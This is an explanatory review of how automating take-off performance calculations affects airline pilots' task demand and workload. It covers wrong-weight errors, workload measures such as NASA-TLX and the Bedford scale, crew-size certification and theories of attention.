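# Pilot workload and task demand when automation performs calculations: evidence from flight deck studies

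## What a crew has to calculate, and who or what now does it

The speed at which pilots raise an airliner's nose on take-off, the engine power it needs and the length of runway it uses depend on the aircraft's weight, the position of its load, the runway, the wind and the temperature. The crew therefore needs new performance figures for every departure: three reference speeds, a thrust setting, flap and trim positions, and the length of runway required.

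Pilots used to do these calculations themselves. In a NASA study, *Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations*, Berman, Dismukes and Jobe (2012) describe crews who added up the weights, looked up balance, speeds and thrust in tables and graphs, and wrote the results on a card propped on the instrument panel. Some operators still worked that way in 2012. Elsewhere, a laptop or tablet, an office on the ground, or the aircraft's flight management system (FMS, the on-board computer that pilots program with route, speeds and fuel) now does most of the arithmetic, and the pilots enter, transfer and check the figures. Wrong figures have destroyed aircraft with both methods.

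### One departure, from passenger count to take-off

On an invented long-haul flight, gate staff scan the boarding passes and count 300 passengers. Most airlines estimate the passengers' weight by multiplying the count by an average that the regulator has approved, and they do the same for the bags. At 80 kg each, the passengers come to 24 tonnes, and 320 bags at 15 kg each add 4.8 tonnes. Cargo staff weigh the freight or take its weight from the shipping papers, and here it comes to 19.2 tonnes. The aircraft with its crew, food and water weighs 122 tonnes. The total of 170 tonnes is the zero fuel weight, which is the weight of the loaded aircraft without its usable fuel.

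The tanks hold 60.5 tonnes of fuel, and taxiing burns half a tonne. That leaves 60 tonnes on board when the take-off begins and gives a take-off weight of 230 tonnes. If the flight then burns 52 tonnes, the landing weight will be 178 tonnes. A pilot preparing this departure therefore works with three quite different numbers that could each be called "the weight". SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff*, a page on an aviation safety site, points out that the loadsheet (the document or message giving the crew the final weights and balance) and a computer screen may use different abbreviations for these weights, and sometimes different units.

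The same list is used to calculate balance, because each load's weight and position together determine the aircraft's centre of gravity. This must lie between a forward and a rearward limit for the aircraft to stay stable and controllable. The centre of gravity also determines the trim, which is the angle of the horizontal tail that lets the pilot raise the nose with a normal pull on the controls. Somebody then compares the results with the aircraft's limits. The zero fuel weight must not overload the joints between wing and body, the landing weight must not overload the structure in a hard touchdown, and the take-off weight must be low enough for the runway.

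The takeoff calculation depends on the runway's length, slope and surface, obstacles beyond its end, wind, and temperature. Heat reduces both engine thrust and lift from the wings. These inputs tend to change late. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Take-off Performance* (2026), a safety notice to operators, calls for a complete recalculation after any change of runway, and after a move to an intersection that leaves less runway ahead. It advises crews to stop the aircraft while they recalculate, and not to adjust the old figures in their heads.

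All of this determines the V-speeds. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilots can begin to stop and still have enough runway. VR is the speed at which they raise the nose, which is 150 knots on the invented flight. V2 is the speed that gives a safe climb if one engine has failed, and the aircraft must reach it by 35 feet above the ground. The same calculation also gives the flap setting, trim and thrust.

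### Why reduced thrust matters

Most take-offs use less than full power, because full power wears out engines. One way to reduce power is a fixed derate, a lower thrust rating that the pilot selects from a short menu. The other is the assumed temperature method. *When Less is More* (Chiles, 2011) gives the example of an aircraft that weighs 147,000 lb (67 tonnes) on a 10°C day, when the runway would allow 157,000 lb (71 tonnes). The crew use a table to find the highest temperature at which the runway would still allow 147,000 lb, which is 35°C, and enter 35 in place of 10. The engines then deliver the thrust for a 35°C day, and the speed of their low-pressure rotor drops from 99.9 to 96.4 per cent.

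Chiles argues that the practice takes nothing away from pilots, although those who distrust it feel that it does. An aircraft that meets every required margin at 35°C exceeds them at 10°C, because the same indicated airspeed corresponds to a lower true speed in cooler, denser air. This can save several hundred feet of runway. Cooler engines are also less likely to suffer the failures that the margins are meant to cover.

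All of that holds if the weight is right. If it is too low, the crew get speeds and thrust that are too low, because the calculation is for a lighter aircraft with runway to spare. At full power they would still raise the nose too early, but the aircraft would be accelerating hard and might well take off safely. A wrong assumed temperature can be dangerous by itself. According to the British report *Boeing 737-76N, 5N-MJI, 21 November 2010* (2014), such an error at Southend in 2010 left a crew too little runway to stop from just below V1.

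The maximum thrust reduction a crew may use depends on the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) general guidance sets the limit at 25 per cent and its European counterpart's at 40. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 22 Derated / Reduced Takeoff Thrust* (2024) recommends 40 for both. Its working group, made up largely of manufacturers and regulators, also held that the surplus that full thrust provides should not count as protection against wrong entries, and that procedures or aircraft systems should deal with these errors at their source. That is reasonable, but it leaves a crew without the surplus when those procedures fail. With the assumed temperature method, the crew can still push the levers to full thrust during the take-off roll, but only if they notice in time that something is wrong. Chiles notes that they cannot do this with a fixed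 derate.

### Four ways to divide the work

Two pilots share the work that remains on the flight deck. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring checks, communicates and supports. The captain and first officer can each take either role, but airlines often divide the preparation by rank, with one pilot leading a step and the other checking it. In all four arrangements below, the pilots also set the flaps and trim themselves.

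| Arrangement | Pilots read | Pilots write or type | Pilots compare | Pilots decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper tables | Loadsheet, fuel gauges, runway charts | Weights, speeds and thrust on a card; speeds into the FMS where fitted | Card with loadsheet and charts | Which chart, row and flap setting apply |
| Calculator on a laptop or tablet | Loadsheet, weather, calculated results | Weight, runway and weather into the calculator; results into the FMS | Each other's results; calculator with FMS | Which thrust option to use; whether the result is plausible |
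| Ground calculation, sent as a printout | Printed weights and speeds | Weights, balance and speeds into the FMS | Forecast with final weights; FMS with printout | Whether a change is big enough to query |
| Ground calculation, sent into the FMS | Values already on the FMS page | Normally nothing | Received values with printout or flight plan, if the airline requires it | Whether to accept |

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) describes how one airline's crew works out take-off speeds and thrust from paper tables. The captain reads the weights and trim aloud from the loadsheet. The first officer writes the weights on a take-off data card, adds the fuel from the gauge, and looks up the take-off weight in the chart for that airport to find the speeds and thrust setting. The captain checks the card and types the speeds into the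 flight management system (FMS). The crew can read the wrong row or column, or use the chart for another type of aircraft. But someone reading a table also sees the values for higher and lower weights next to the right one.

FedEx put laptops on the flight deck for performance calculations in the early 1990s (Werfelman, 2012, *Standard Equipment*). Their successors are electronic flight bags (EFBs), tablets or laptops that hold charts, manuals and often a performance calculator. In the ATSB's example, using the calculator takes more steps than the paper method. The first officer copies the weather onto the card, opens the program and overwrites the data left from the previous take-off. Pressing "calculate" gives the maximum weight for the runway. The first officer then enters the planned weight, presses "calculate" again, copies the speeds and thrust onto the card and deletes the weight.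 The captain checks the weather and runway entries, enters the actual take-off weight, recalculates and compares the results.

That second calculation is an independent check (one that uses a different source, entry or calculation from the thing it checks) of the weight entry. It does not independently check the runway and weather entries, because the captain inspects them but does not re-enter them. Finally, one of the pilots compares VR and V2 with another data card as a gross error check, a quick test of whether a figure is of a plausible size. Other programs work differently, and the ATSB does not present this one as typical.

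At one large international carrier that Berman and colleagues consulted, a central office sends the crew three messages by datalink, which they receive on paper. The first arrives at the gate with planned weights, which the crew type into the FMS before looking up speeds on a card. The second arrives before pushback, and its figures are usually close to final. The third normally arrives during taxi, and the crew is not allowed to take off without it. The first officer then announces "I'm going head-down", looks away from the taxiway and corrects the figures in the FMS. The captain compares the FMS with the flight display, but not with the third message.

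This airline also tells its pilots to call the dispatcher when the final weight differs from the forecast by more than a set amount. If the final weight is lower, the dispatcher will usually approve the departure. Nobody has to find out why, although a falsely low weight leads to calculated speeds and thrust that are too low.

In one variant, the crew start the exchange by sending an estimated take-off weight to a computer on the ground, which returns speeds and thrust. The crew enter these into the FMS only after the loadsheet confirms the estimate. The pilots still supply the most important input, though the calculation happens hundreds of miles away.

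**Figures sent straight into the FMS.** At the other large international carrier in the NASA study, weights and speeds usually appeared in the FMS without anyone on the flight deck typing them, but the pilots had to accept them. When Berman and colleagues spoke to the airline, it had no formal procedure for comparing the transmitted figures with the printed weights or the flight plan. When the link was not in use, the crew typed the figures from the printout, so they needed to stay in practice at a task they seldom did.

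Airlines combine these arrangements in various ways. Some flight management systems also calculate approximate speeds from their stored weight and fuel data, which the crew can compare with the speeds on the tablet or printout. Berman and colleagues judge that redistributing the tasks has made them simpler for some people but made the whole process harder for everyone involved to follow, and therefore harder to cross-check.

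### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose the first officer of the invented flight reads the zero fuel weight off the loadsheet and types 170 into the box for take-off weight. The correct figure is 230, so the entered weight is 26 per cent too low.

The effect on the speeds follows from how a wing works. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, and to leave the ground the aircraft needs lift about equal to its weight. The speed required therefore varies roughly with the square root of the weight:

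wrong speed ≈ right speed × √(wrong weight ÷ right weight) = 150 × √(170 ÷ 230) ≈ 129 knots

The rule is approximate, since flap setting, runway and minimum control speeds also affect the speed, but it is fairly close. The aviation website Code7700 gives VR for a Boeing 747 as 161 knots at 353 tonnes and 129 knots at 240 tonnes. The rule predicts 133 knots for the lower weight.

At 129 knots and the usual nose-up angle, the hypothetical aircraft's wings produce about 74 per cent of the lift it needs. When the pilot pulls back, the nose rises but the wheels stay on the runway. Pulling harder adds drag and brings the tail closer to the ground. The thrust setting came from the same calculation and is also too low.

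The square root also makes the mistake harder to see, because it turns a 26 per cent error in weight into a 14 per cent error in speed. And 129 knots is a plausible speed for this aircraft, which would need about 133 knots for a short flight with the same load and only ten tonnes of fuel.

Boeing's published worst case is larger. Santoni and Terhune (2000), cited by Berman and colleagues, put the error in VR at up to 36 knots on long-range types such as the 747 and 777 when a crew enter the zero fuel weight as the take-off weight, or enter kilograms for pounds. The square-root rule makes that figure plausible for the first mistake. If the correct VR were 170 knots, a 36-knot error would mean that fuel made up about 38 per cent of the take-off weight, as it might on a very long flight. A wrong flap setting could also put VR out by as much as 25 knots on the 757.

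What happens to the error next depends on the arrangement. With an on-board calculator, the captain may copy 129 into the FMS correctly and the first officer may confirm that the screen reads 129. SKYbrary describes the weakness of this check, which establishes that someone entered the value but not that the value is right. However, if the crew entered the zero fuel weight and the fuel separately into the FMS, it holds the correct 230 tonnes, and anyone who compares the two devices could see the discrepancy.

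An error made on the ground can leave no such trace. If an agent enters 200 passengers instead of 300, the zero fuel weight comes out eight tonnes low, and the loadsheet, the printout and the FMS all show the same wrong figure. The resulting speed error is less than three knots, but the figures would also match if the weight error were larger. The crew can't rely on the aircraft to reject the entry either, since the Civil Aviation Authority says that the automation on most modern types may accept a wrong weight, runway or temperature and use it as though it were correct.

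### Task demand and workload

Counting the keystrokes under each arrangement measures task demand rather than workload. Task demand is what a task objectively requires in steps, time and attention, whoever performs it. Workload is the effort a particular pilot needs to meet that demand at a particular moment. Recalculating for a new runway has the same task demand at the gate with twenty minutes to spare as on the taxiway with three, but the workload differs. It also differs between a pilot who joined the fleet last week and one who has flown the type for ten years.

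Workload and task demand can even move in opposite directions. A ground office that does the calculations reduces task demand on the flight deck, but it doesn't have final weights until the doors close, so the pilots' remaining work arrives in the last minutes. SKYbrary summarises observations of working crews in which workload rose as departure approached and interruptions increasingly broke up the captain's routine.

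Automating these calculations raises three questions. The first is whether crews now have less work, or only different work at a worse time. The second is whether they make fewer errors, since a calculator that never gets the arithmetic wrong will still accept a weight of 170 tonnes entered in place of 230. The third is whether crews have come to depend on figures they cannot judge. A pilot who spent years using the tables might find 129 knots odd for a 230-tonne aircraft, but one who has only read the answer off a screen may have nothing to compare it with.

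## How pilot workload and task demand are measured

A stopwatch is enough to measure the task demand of typing a weight into a tablet. Workload is harder to measure because it has no unit. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, point out that nobody can compare a person's rating with the "actual" workload of a task, and that the scale has no clear zero or upper limit. Researchers therefore measure workload indirectly, by asking pilots how hard the work was, timing tasks, counting errors, and recording eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals. Several of these methods work better for pilots flying by hand than for pilots calculating or checking a figure.

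### NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that measures mental workload. *Categorization of Select Cockpit Performance Evaluation Techniques* (Brighton and Klaus, 2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of its kind. Hart and Staveland developed its six scales from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulation, in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. For each scale, the pilot marks a 12 cm line, and the researcher converts the mark to a number from 1 to 100.

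- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, calculating, remembering, looking and searching the task took.
- **Physical demand:** how much pushing, pulling, turning and similar activity it took.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the pilot felt.
- **Performance:** how successful the pilot thinks they were. This scale runs from good to poor, so a high number is bad.
- **Effort:** how hard the pilot had to work, mentally and physically, to perform at that level.
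- **Frustration:** how insecure, irritated or stressed the pilot felt, as opposed to content and relaxed.

People mean different things by "workload". One pilot may base a rating on how difficult the task was, and another on how hard they tried. To allow for this, each pilot also compares the six scales in pairs. In each of the 15 pairs, the pilot picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the pilot picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15.

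score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a first officer has just entered late weights and speeds while the aircraft was taxiing, and fills in the questionnaire like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
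| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64, while the plain average of the six ratings is 300 ÷ 6 = 50. Most of the difference arises because time pressure was chosen in all of its comparisons and physical demand in none.

Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, of which 29 had tried both versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick", Hart wrote. Either version is fine within one study, but it's risky to compare scores between studies that calculated them differently, because a 64 from one laboratory and a 50 from another may describe the same experience.

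The overall score can also hide the change that automation brings. For example, a pilot might rate the paper tables 80 for mental demand and 50 for time pressure, and the tablet 50 and 80. If the two scales carry equal weight and nothing else differs, the overall scores are identical, even though the tablet required less thinking and put the pilot under more time pressure. Comparing the two methods therefore requires the separate ratings, which at least 40 of the studies in Hart's review analysed instead of an overall score.

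Hart and Staveland tested the questionnaire on six men who performed 13 tasks, including serial arithmetic and logical reasoning. The scales distinguished between kinds of load. Mental demand contributed most to the workload of logical reasoning, and physical demand contributed most in a task of keeping an unstable display under control. In mental tasks with a time limit, mental demand and time pressure mattered equally. The six ratings together accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in single ratings of overall workload, but this is limited evidence of the questionnaire's accuracy because the same men gave both sets of ratings.

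Because of the performance scale, reported workload is lower when a pilot misses an error in a computed figure than when they notice it. A first officer who has typed 170 tonnes instead of 230, and hasn't noticed, will rate their performance as good, which in the example above was a rating of 30. If the first officer had known about the error and answered 90, the workload score would have risen from 64 to 72.

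### Ratings in flight

NASA-TLX has six scales and 15 comparisons, which a working crew doesn't have time to fill in, so researchers usually give it afterwards, when the pilot has forgotten some of what happened. Test pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, helped to develop a quicker ten-point scale, which Roscoe describes in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*. It rates spare capacity, the attention a pilot has left for other tasks.

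A pilot rates workload on the Bedford scale by answering up to three questions. The first is whether the task could be completed. If not, the rating is 10. The second is whether the workload was tolerable. If not, the rating is 7 to 9, ranging from very little spare capacity at 7 to none at 9, where there is serious doubt that the pilot can keep up the effort. The third is whether the workload was satisfactory without reduction. If not, the rating is 4 to 6, and the pilot can't give additional tasks all the attention they deserve. If it was, the rating is 1 to 3, and even at 3 the pilot has enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks.

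A rating on the Bedford scale depends on how the researcher defines the task, because any effort the pilot puts into something else counts as spare capacity. Suppose a captain spends three minutes steering towards the runway while checking the final weights. The captain might rate those minutes 3 if the task is "taxi to the runway", since the checking then counts as spare capacity, but 6 if the task is "taxi and check the final figures". Researchers who use the scale to study automated calculation therefore have to state whether the task includes the checking.

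Roscoe also warns that the intervals between ratings need not be equal, so a step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same change in workload as a step from 7 to 8. One pilot's 5 is also not comparable with another's. The scale is most useful for comparing the same pilot's ratings of two procedures or two pieces of equipment. It does not show whether the workload came from arithmetic, time pressure or a confusing screen.

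Instantaneous self-assessment is quicker still. At set intervals, often every two minutes, a light or tone prompts the person to press one of five buttons, ranging from underused to overloaded. The ratings form a curve over time, so a researcher can see workload rise when the loadsheet arrives. But a reference page, *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)*, mentions worries that the prompts disturb air traffic controllers' work, particularly under heavy stress. On a flight deck, a prompt could interrupt the comparison of figures that the researcher wants to study.

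### Timing the tasks

Unlike these ratings, time-line analysis measures task demand directly, at least for the part of a task that an observer can see. *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*, by Stone, Gulick and Gabriel, describes the version that the Douglas Aircraft Company used in designing airliners. The analyst divides the flight into segments, each bounded by an event such as releasing the brakes or reaching 1,000 feet. The aircraft's performance determines how long each segment lasts. The analyst then lists everything each pilot must do in each segment, down to moving a hand to a switch, and assigns every action a duration based on mock-up trials, films of real flights or a formula for how long a hand takes to reach a given distance.

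index = time required ÷ time available

If a first officer has 9 minutes of tasks in the 12 minutes before take-off, the index is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. If a late loadsheet adds 2 minutes of reading, typing and comparing, the index rises to 11 ÷ 12 = 0.92. At 1.0, the first officer would have no slack. Above 1.0, the first officer has to hurry or leave something out, or the crew has to stop the aircraft to make more time.

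Douglas checked its stored times against videotapes of 122 tasks in flight. The correlation was 0.81, so the stored times accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the real ones. This is good support for the timings of visible actions. The method is also good at finding small tasks that new equipment adds. When the analysts compared an FMS-equipped aircraft with an older type on a descent into New York's LaGuardia airport, the captain's index for approach and landing was slightly higher in the FMS-equipped aircraft, because the captain had to reset the scale of the navigation display and took longer to read the altimeter.

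Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out mental activity, which matters a great deal for checking. One entry in their database allows 0.2 seconds for a pilot to verify that a button has lit up, which is reasonable for a light. A pilot may also need only a moment to read "129 knots" on a screen, but deciding whether 129 is plausible for a 230-tonne aircraft takes knowledge and thought that a camera cannot record. Under this method, replacing a table with a button marked "accept" therefore appears to reduce workload with almost no drawback, whether or not anyone still thinks about the answer.

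### When two tasks compete

Time-line analysis also treats all minutes alike. The Douglas program added up tasks as though a pilot did them one after another, but people can listen while setting a switch. Listening to one set of numbers while reading another is much harder. Multiple-channel models account for this difference by sorting tasks by the kind of attention they use.

In a recent example, Harris and Scott (2024), in *Development and Proof of Concept of a Predictive Model of Flight Deck Cognitive Workload*, start from a time-line and have an expert rate the difficulty of each task as 0, 1, 3 or 5 under five headings, one of which is verifying and checking. Each task also gets a category, such as visual and verbal for reading text. When two tasks overlap, a table supplies a conflict factor between 1 and 2, and the calculation becomes:

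predicted workload = (load of task A + load of task B) × conflict factor + load from surroundings

Suppose a pilot is comparing the loadsheet with the FMS, a task with a load of 3, and the surroundings add 2. If the pilot is also listening to a clearance from the controller, with a load of 3, the conflict factor for reading and listening to words is 1.6, and the predicted load is (3 + 3) × 1.6 + 2 = 11.6. If the second task is instead moving a flap lever, also with a load of 3, the factor is 1.2 and the predicted load is 9.2. A time-line would give both situations the same index if the tasks took equally long.

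The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for this particular model. Harris and Scott compared its predictions with Bedford ratings for one approach and landing in a Boeing 777, using data from three pilots and no statistical test. When smoothed over ten tasks at a time, the predicted curve roughly followed the ratings, but its values were about four times as high. They cite average correlations of 0.21 to 0.61 between earlier models and workload measures. They also found that people classified tasks inconsistently, especially when deciding what counted as checking or verifying, and cut their original nine headings to five partly for this reason. If specialists disagree about how to classify checks, predictions of workload for checking deserve less trust than those for steering.

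### Extra tasks, errors and glances

Researchers can also estimate a pilot's spare capacity by adding a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main task is taking more of the pilot's attention. *Workload (OGHFA BN)*, a briefing note on aviation human factors, adds that the secondary task must be demanding enough to use up the spare capacity, and that it may interfere with the main one. Interference is a serious problem when the main task involves calculations, because remembering a row of digits for the experimenter would compete directly with remembering a take-off weight. Pressing a button might compete too little to reveal anything about workload.

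Errors are what matter most for safety, but they are a crude measure of workload. When a pilot flies by hand, instruments continuously record how far the aircraft strays from its target height and speed. But a calculated take-off weight is either right or wrong, and nearly always right, so researchers need very many calculations, or deliberately planted errors, to learn much. They also can't tell from a correct answer how much effort it took. One pilot may reach it easily, and another only by neglecting everything else for two minutes.

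Head-down time, the time a pilot spends looking at a device or document inside the cockpit, measures part of a task's demand. The Douglas program estimated it by adding up the time for every task that kept a pilot's eyes inside, and counted the rest as time available for looking out. It then combined the results for both pilots, which is important during taxi because a minute on the tablet is less of a worry if the other pilot is looking out of the window. The result is only an estimate from a list of tasks, whereas video or an eye tracker can show what the pilots actually did.

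An eye tracker uses a camera to follow the gaze and record fixations (pauses), saccades (jumps between them), blinks and pupil width. For studying how pilots check figures, the order of glances is often the most useful information. A gaze that moves from the loadsheet to the FMS and back shows that the pilot could have compared the figures, whereas a pilot whose gaze never lands on the loadsheet can't have read the figure there during that time. The tracker can't establish whether a pilot who looked at both numbers noticed that they differed.

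### Heart, breathing and brain

Researchers use physiological measures because they provide a continuous record without interrupting anyone. At Bedford, test pilots wore two electrodes on the chest, and Roscoe compared their heart rates with their ratings. The reasoning is that a demanding task puts the brain into a state of readiness, or arousal, which tends to raise heart rate. The time between heartbeats also varies slightly. This variability often shrinks under mental load, but Roscoe did not find any of the available ways of scoring it reliable.

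Heart rate and workload ratings agreed poorly in about one pilot in five. Roscoe did not know why, but suggested that heart rate may not reflect arousal in some people. He found both measures most useful when a pilot was flying a demanding task by hand, and less useful when the pilot was only monitoring. They are therefore less useful for studying pilots who check automated calculations. Heart rate variability may measure workload better than heart rate does in such studies.

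A small validation study, *A Multidimensional Method for Pilot Workload Assessment and Diagnosis* (Wang, Lu and Fu, 2020), produced mixed results. Ten students with no flying experience trained for six hours in a Boeing 777 simulator, and each then flew from San Jose to San Francisco. They flew the departure by hand, watched the autopilot fly the cruise, and flew the approach by hand without full instrument guidance. The researchers expected the approach to be hardest and the cruise easiest.

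| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 26.9 in departure, 31.1 in cruise, 46.6 in approach; only the approach stood out |
| Movement of the controls | Most in approach; column movement least in cruise |
| Breathing rate | About 8 breaths a minute faster in approach than in cruise |
| Heart rate | No significant difference |
| Fixations, saccades, blinks and pupil width | No significant differences |

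Wang and colleagues conclude that their method, which combines physiological, control and flight measurements into one index, can distinguish levels of workload. The index and NASA-TLX both separated the approach from the other two phases, but neither separated the departure from the cruise. The result for the controls was nearly inevitable, because people move the controls less when the autopilot is flying. With only ten participants, the lack of differences in heart rate and eye movements doesn't show that these measures are useless. The three phases also always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the scores. The participants did not have to do any calculations in the study.

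Brain recordings may offer a more direct measure of thinking. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It responds within a fraction of a second, but blinks and jaw movements disturb the signal, which is a problem when pilots have to read figures aloud. Near-infrared imaging shines light through the skull to track changes in blood oxygen. These changes take several seconds to develop, and a quick check of a speed may be over by then.

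Researchers increasingly feed such signals to a classifier, a program that learns from examples to label a stretch of data as low or high workload. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing*, report that in earlier work a classifier using both EEG and heart signals was correct more than 90 per cent of the time. But when they tested a display that shows two pilots each other's workload, they set the workload themselves by making the tasks easy or hard instead of using a classifier, so that classification errors would not affect the results.

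What a classifier's 90 per cent accuracy means depends on how it was tested. If it is trained and tested on data from the same pilot on the same day, it can learn that pilot's peculiarities. Testing it on a new pilot is harder, and Roscoe's advice to compare each pilot only with themselves is a reason to expect worse results there. Real flights are harder still, because pilots talk and move about, the aircraft vibrates, and the difficult minutes aren't planned. Researchers then have to use ratings to decide which minutes count as high workload, and the classifier can't be more trustworthy than those ratings. Even a classifier that passes both tests for flying would need a separate test for checking, where a careful comparison and an empty glance look much the same from outside.

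### Why the measures disagree

When two measures of workload disagree, often both are accurate but measure different things. Berg and Sheridan (1985), in *Effect of Time Span and Task Load on Pilot Mental Workload*, had pilots fly a simulated business jet under two kinds of load, one with heavy hand-flying and the other with a lot to remember and plan. The pilots rated the hand-flying as harder, but they held altitude less accurately when they had to remember and plan.

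In a second experiment with heavier loads, the number of mental tasks no longer affected how well the pilots held height or speed. Pilots who were busy flying by hand got many more of the mental tasks wrong. Ratings and flying accuracy were correlated only when workload was high, presumably because below that level pilots could keep flying accurately by trying harder.

Pilots with little experience flew about as accurately as the others and gave similar ratings, but they made many more errors in the mental tasks. A researcher who had collected only ratings and flight paths would have concluded that the two groups were coping equally well. Leaving out errors would be a mistake when studying calculated figures, because the danger is a wrong number and the aircraft may be stationary.

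Hart's review gives another reason why workload ratings and time-lines can disagree. Watching for a rare event looks undemanding and requires few actions, so a time-line would put its workload near zero. But people can rate the workload as extremely high because the task is so dull. This matters when automation takes over calculations and leaves pilots to monitor it.

### Averages, peaks and low scores

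The first officer with 11 minutes of tasks in the last 12 minutes has an index of 0.92, which is tight but possible. Suppose two of those 11 minutes are work on a loadsheet that arrives with four minutes left, when three minutes of other tasks remain. The index for the last four minutes is then 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so the first officer can't finish everything in time, even though the index for the whole period is below 1. Averaged over an eight-hour flight, the two minutes of loadsheet work would add only 0.004 to the index, too little to notice.

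Stone and colleagues looked at short segments for this reason, after finding acceptable averages. Questionnaires have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Harris and Scott point out that when a pilot rates a task afterwards, it is unclear whether the rating refers to the peak, the average or the moment of asking. In *Beyond Bedford*, Ridgway, Shattock and Hare (2018) propose that test pilots rate their maximum effort and say how long it lasted. That would suit late loadsheets well, because two minutes of overload just before take-off and twenty minutes of steady work at the gate need different remedies.

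Low workload scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones, because a score can fall when a pilot skips a task. If the first officer in the example drops a comparison that takes a minute and a half, the index for the last four minutes falls from 1.25 to 0.88, and the workload problem appears to be solved. Hart and Staveland note that people keep their workload down by shedding tasks or accepting a lower standard. A low rating after a switch to automatic figures may mean that the check has become easy, that the pilot has stopped doing it, or that the pilot has so little to do that attention drifts. To tell these apart, researchers need to record what the pilot checked, or plant a wrong figure and see who finds it.

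### How many pilots an aircraft needs

These problems matter in practice when a manufacturer asks a regulator to approve the minimum crew for a new aircraft. The US rule, section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Minimum flight crew*), requires a crew large enough for safe operation, given each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of operation. Appendix D to Part 25, in the version in force in June 2026, lists six functions that the regulator considers: flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, operating and monitoring engines and systems, and command decisions. The list does not explicitly mention calculating take-off figures.

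The rule sets no maximum score on any workload scale, and choosing one would be hard. Hart thought the field was far from having a "redline" for NASA-TLX, a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. In its guidance, *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), the FAA admits that workload is far less straightforward to evaluate than access to the controls, and adds that the workload evaluation usually dominates the decision. The amount of evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the case. The cases listed in the guidance include a new model, a modification that removes a crew member and a change that adds substantially to anyone's workload.

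Without a set limit on workload, manufacturers have compared new aircraft with existing ones. Douglas wanted its MD-80 airliner to be flown by two pilots at a time when crew size was publicly disputed. The company compared the MD-80's time-line with that of an aircraft already in service. It also flew 55 flights over nine days in the crowded airspace of the eastern United States, with one FAA pilot and one Douglas pilot in each crew. A presidential task force called such comparison the only generally accepted method of evaluating workload, and wanted better ratings from qualified pilots to supplement it.

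Comparing a new aircraft with an older one is a reasonable way to decide whether two people can fly it, but is much less informative about calculated figures. Stone and colleagues' example flight begins with the aircraft ready for take-off, after the crew have finished the preparation. A comparison also carries over the older aircraft's problems, so if late loadsheets overload crews on both types, the new one still passes.

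European certification also includes a design rule, CS 25.1302, which requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the installed equipment and that, as far as practicable, the equipment lets them manage reasonably expected errors. This addresses errors such as a mistyped weight more directly than counting minutes does. But the rule covers only equipment installed in the aircraft, and many performance calculators run on portable tablets, which airlines use under separate operating rules.

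The current debate is about reducing flight crews from two pilots to one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of flights where one pilot flies during cruise while the other rests, and of flights with only one pilot throughout. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks. The study concluded that with present cockpits nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two, according to *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025). *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

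A time-line would show low average workload in a quiet cruise, which might well suggest that one pilot is enough, but the average leaves out the risks that critics raise. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, whose members have an interest in the outcome, lists single-pilot workload among the elevated risks, along with fatigue, incapacitation and developing problems that nobody manages in time. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) also names the absence of cross-checking. With two pilots on duty at both ends of the flight, a second pilot would still check the take-off figures, but the landing figures might go unchecked if the pilot alone in the cruise calculated them and entered them in the computer before the other returned from rest.

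## What theories of attention and automation predict

Psychological theories make different predictions about what happens when a machine takes over a pilot's calculations, so experiments can distinguish at least some of them. A pilot who rates a departure as easy may have had attention to spare or may have stopped checking, and existing theories can account for either outcome. Most of the main ideas were published before FedEx first put laptops on the flight deck.

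### Freed attention

In the simplest theory, attention is a limited supply. A pilot uses some of it to find a row in a table, remember a weight while looking for the right column, and add fuel to zero fuel weight. When automation does these tasks, the pilot has more attention left for the radio, the taxi route and the other pilot.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens refined this idea by dividing attention into multiple, partly separate resources. Seeing and hearing use different resources, as do words and spatial layouts, and thinking and moving. Tasks therefore interfere with each other most when they need the same resource, as in Harris and Scott's workload model. The theory predicts that a tablet will bring only partial relief, because the pilot no longer searches and calculates but still has to read digits, remember them briefly and type them. This should free a good deal of attention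 for planning the departure, but much less for reading another document at the same time.

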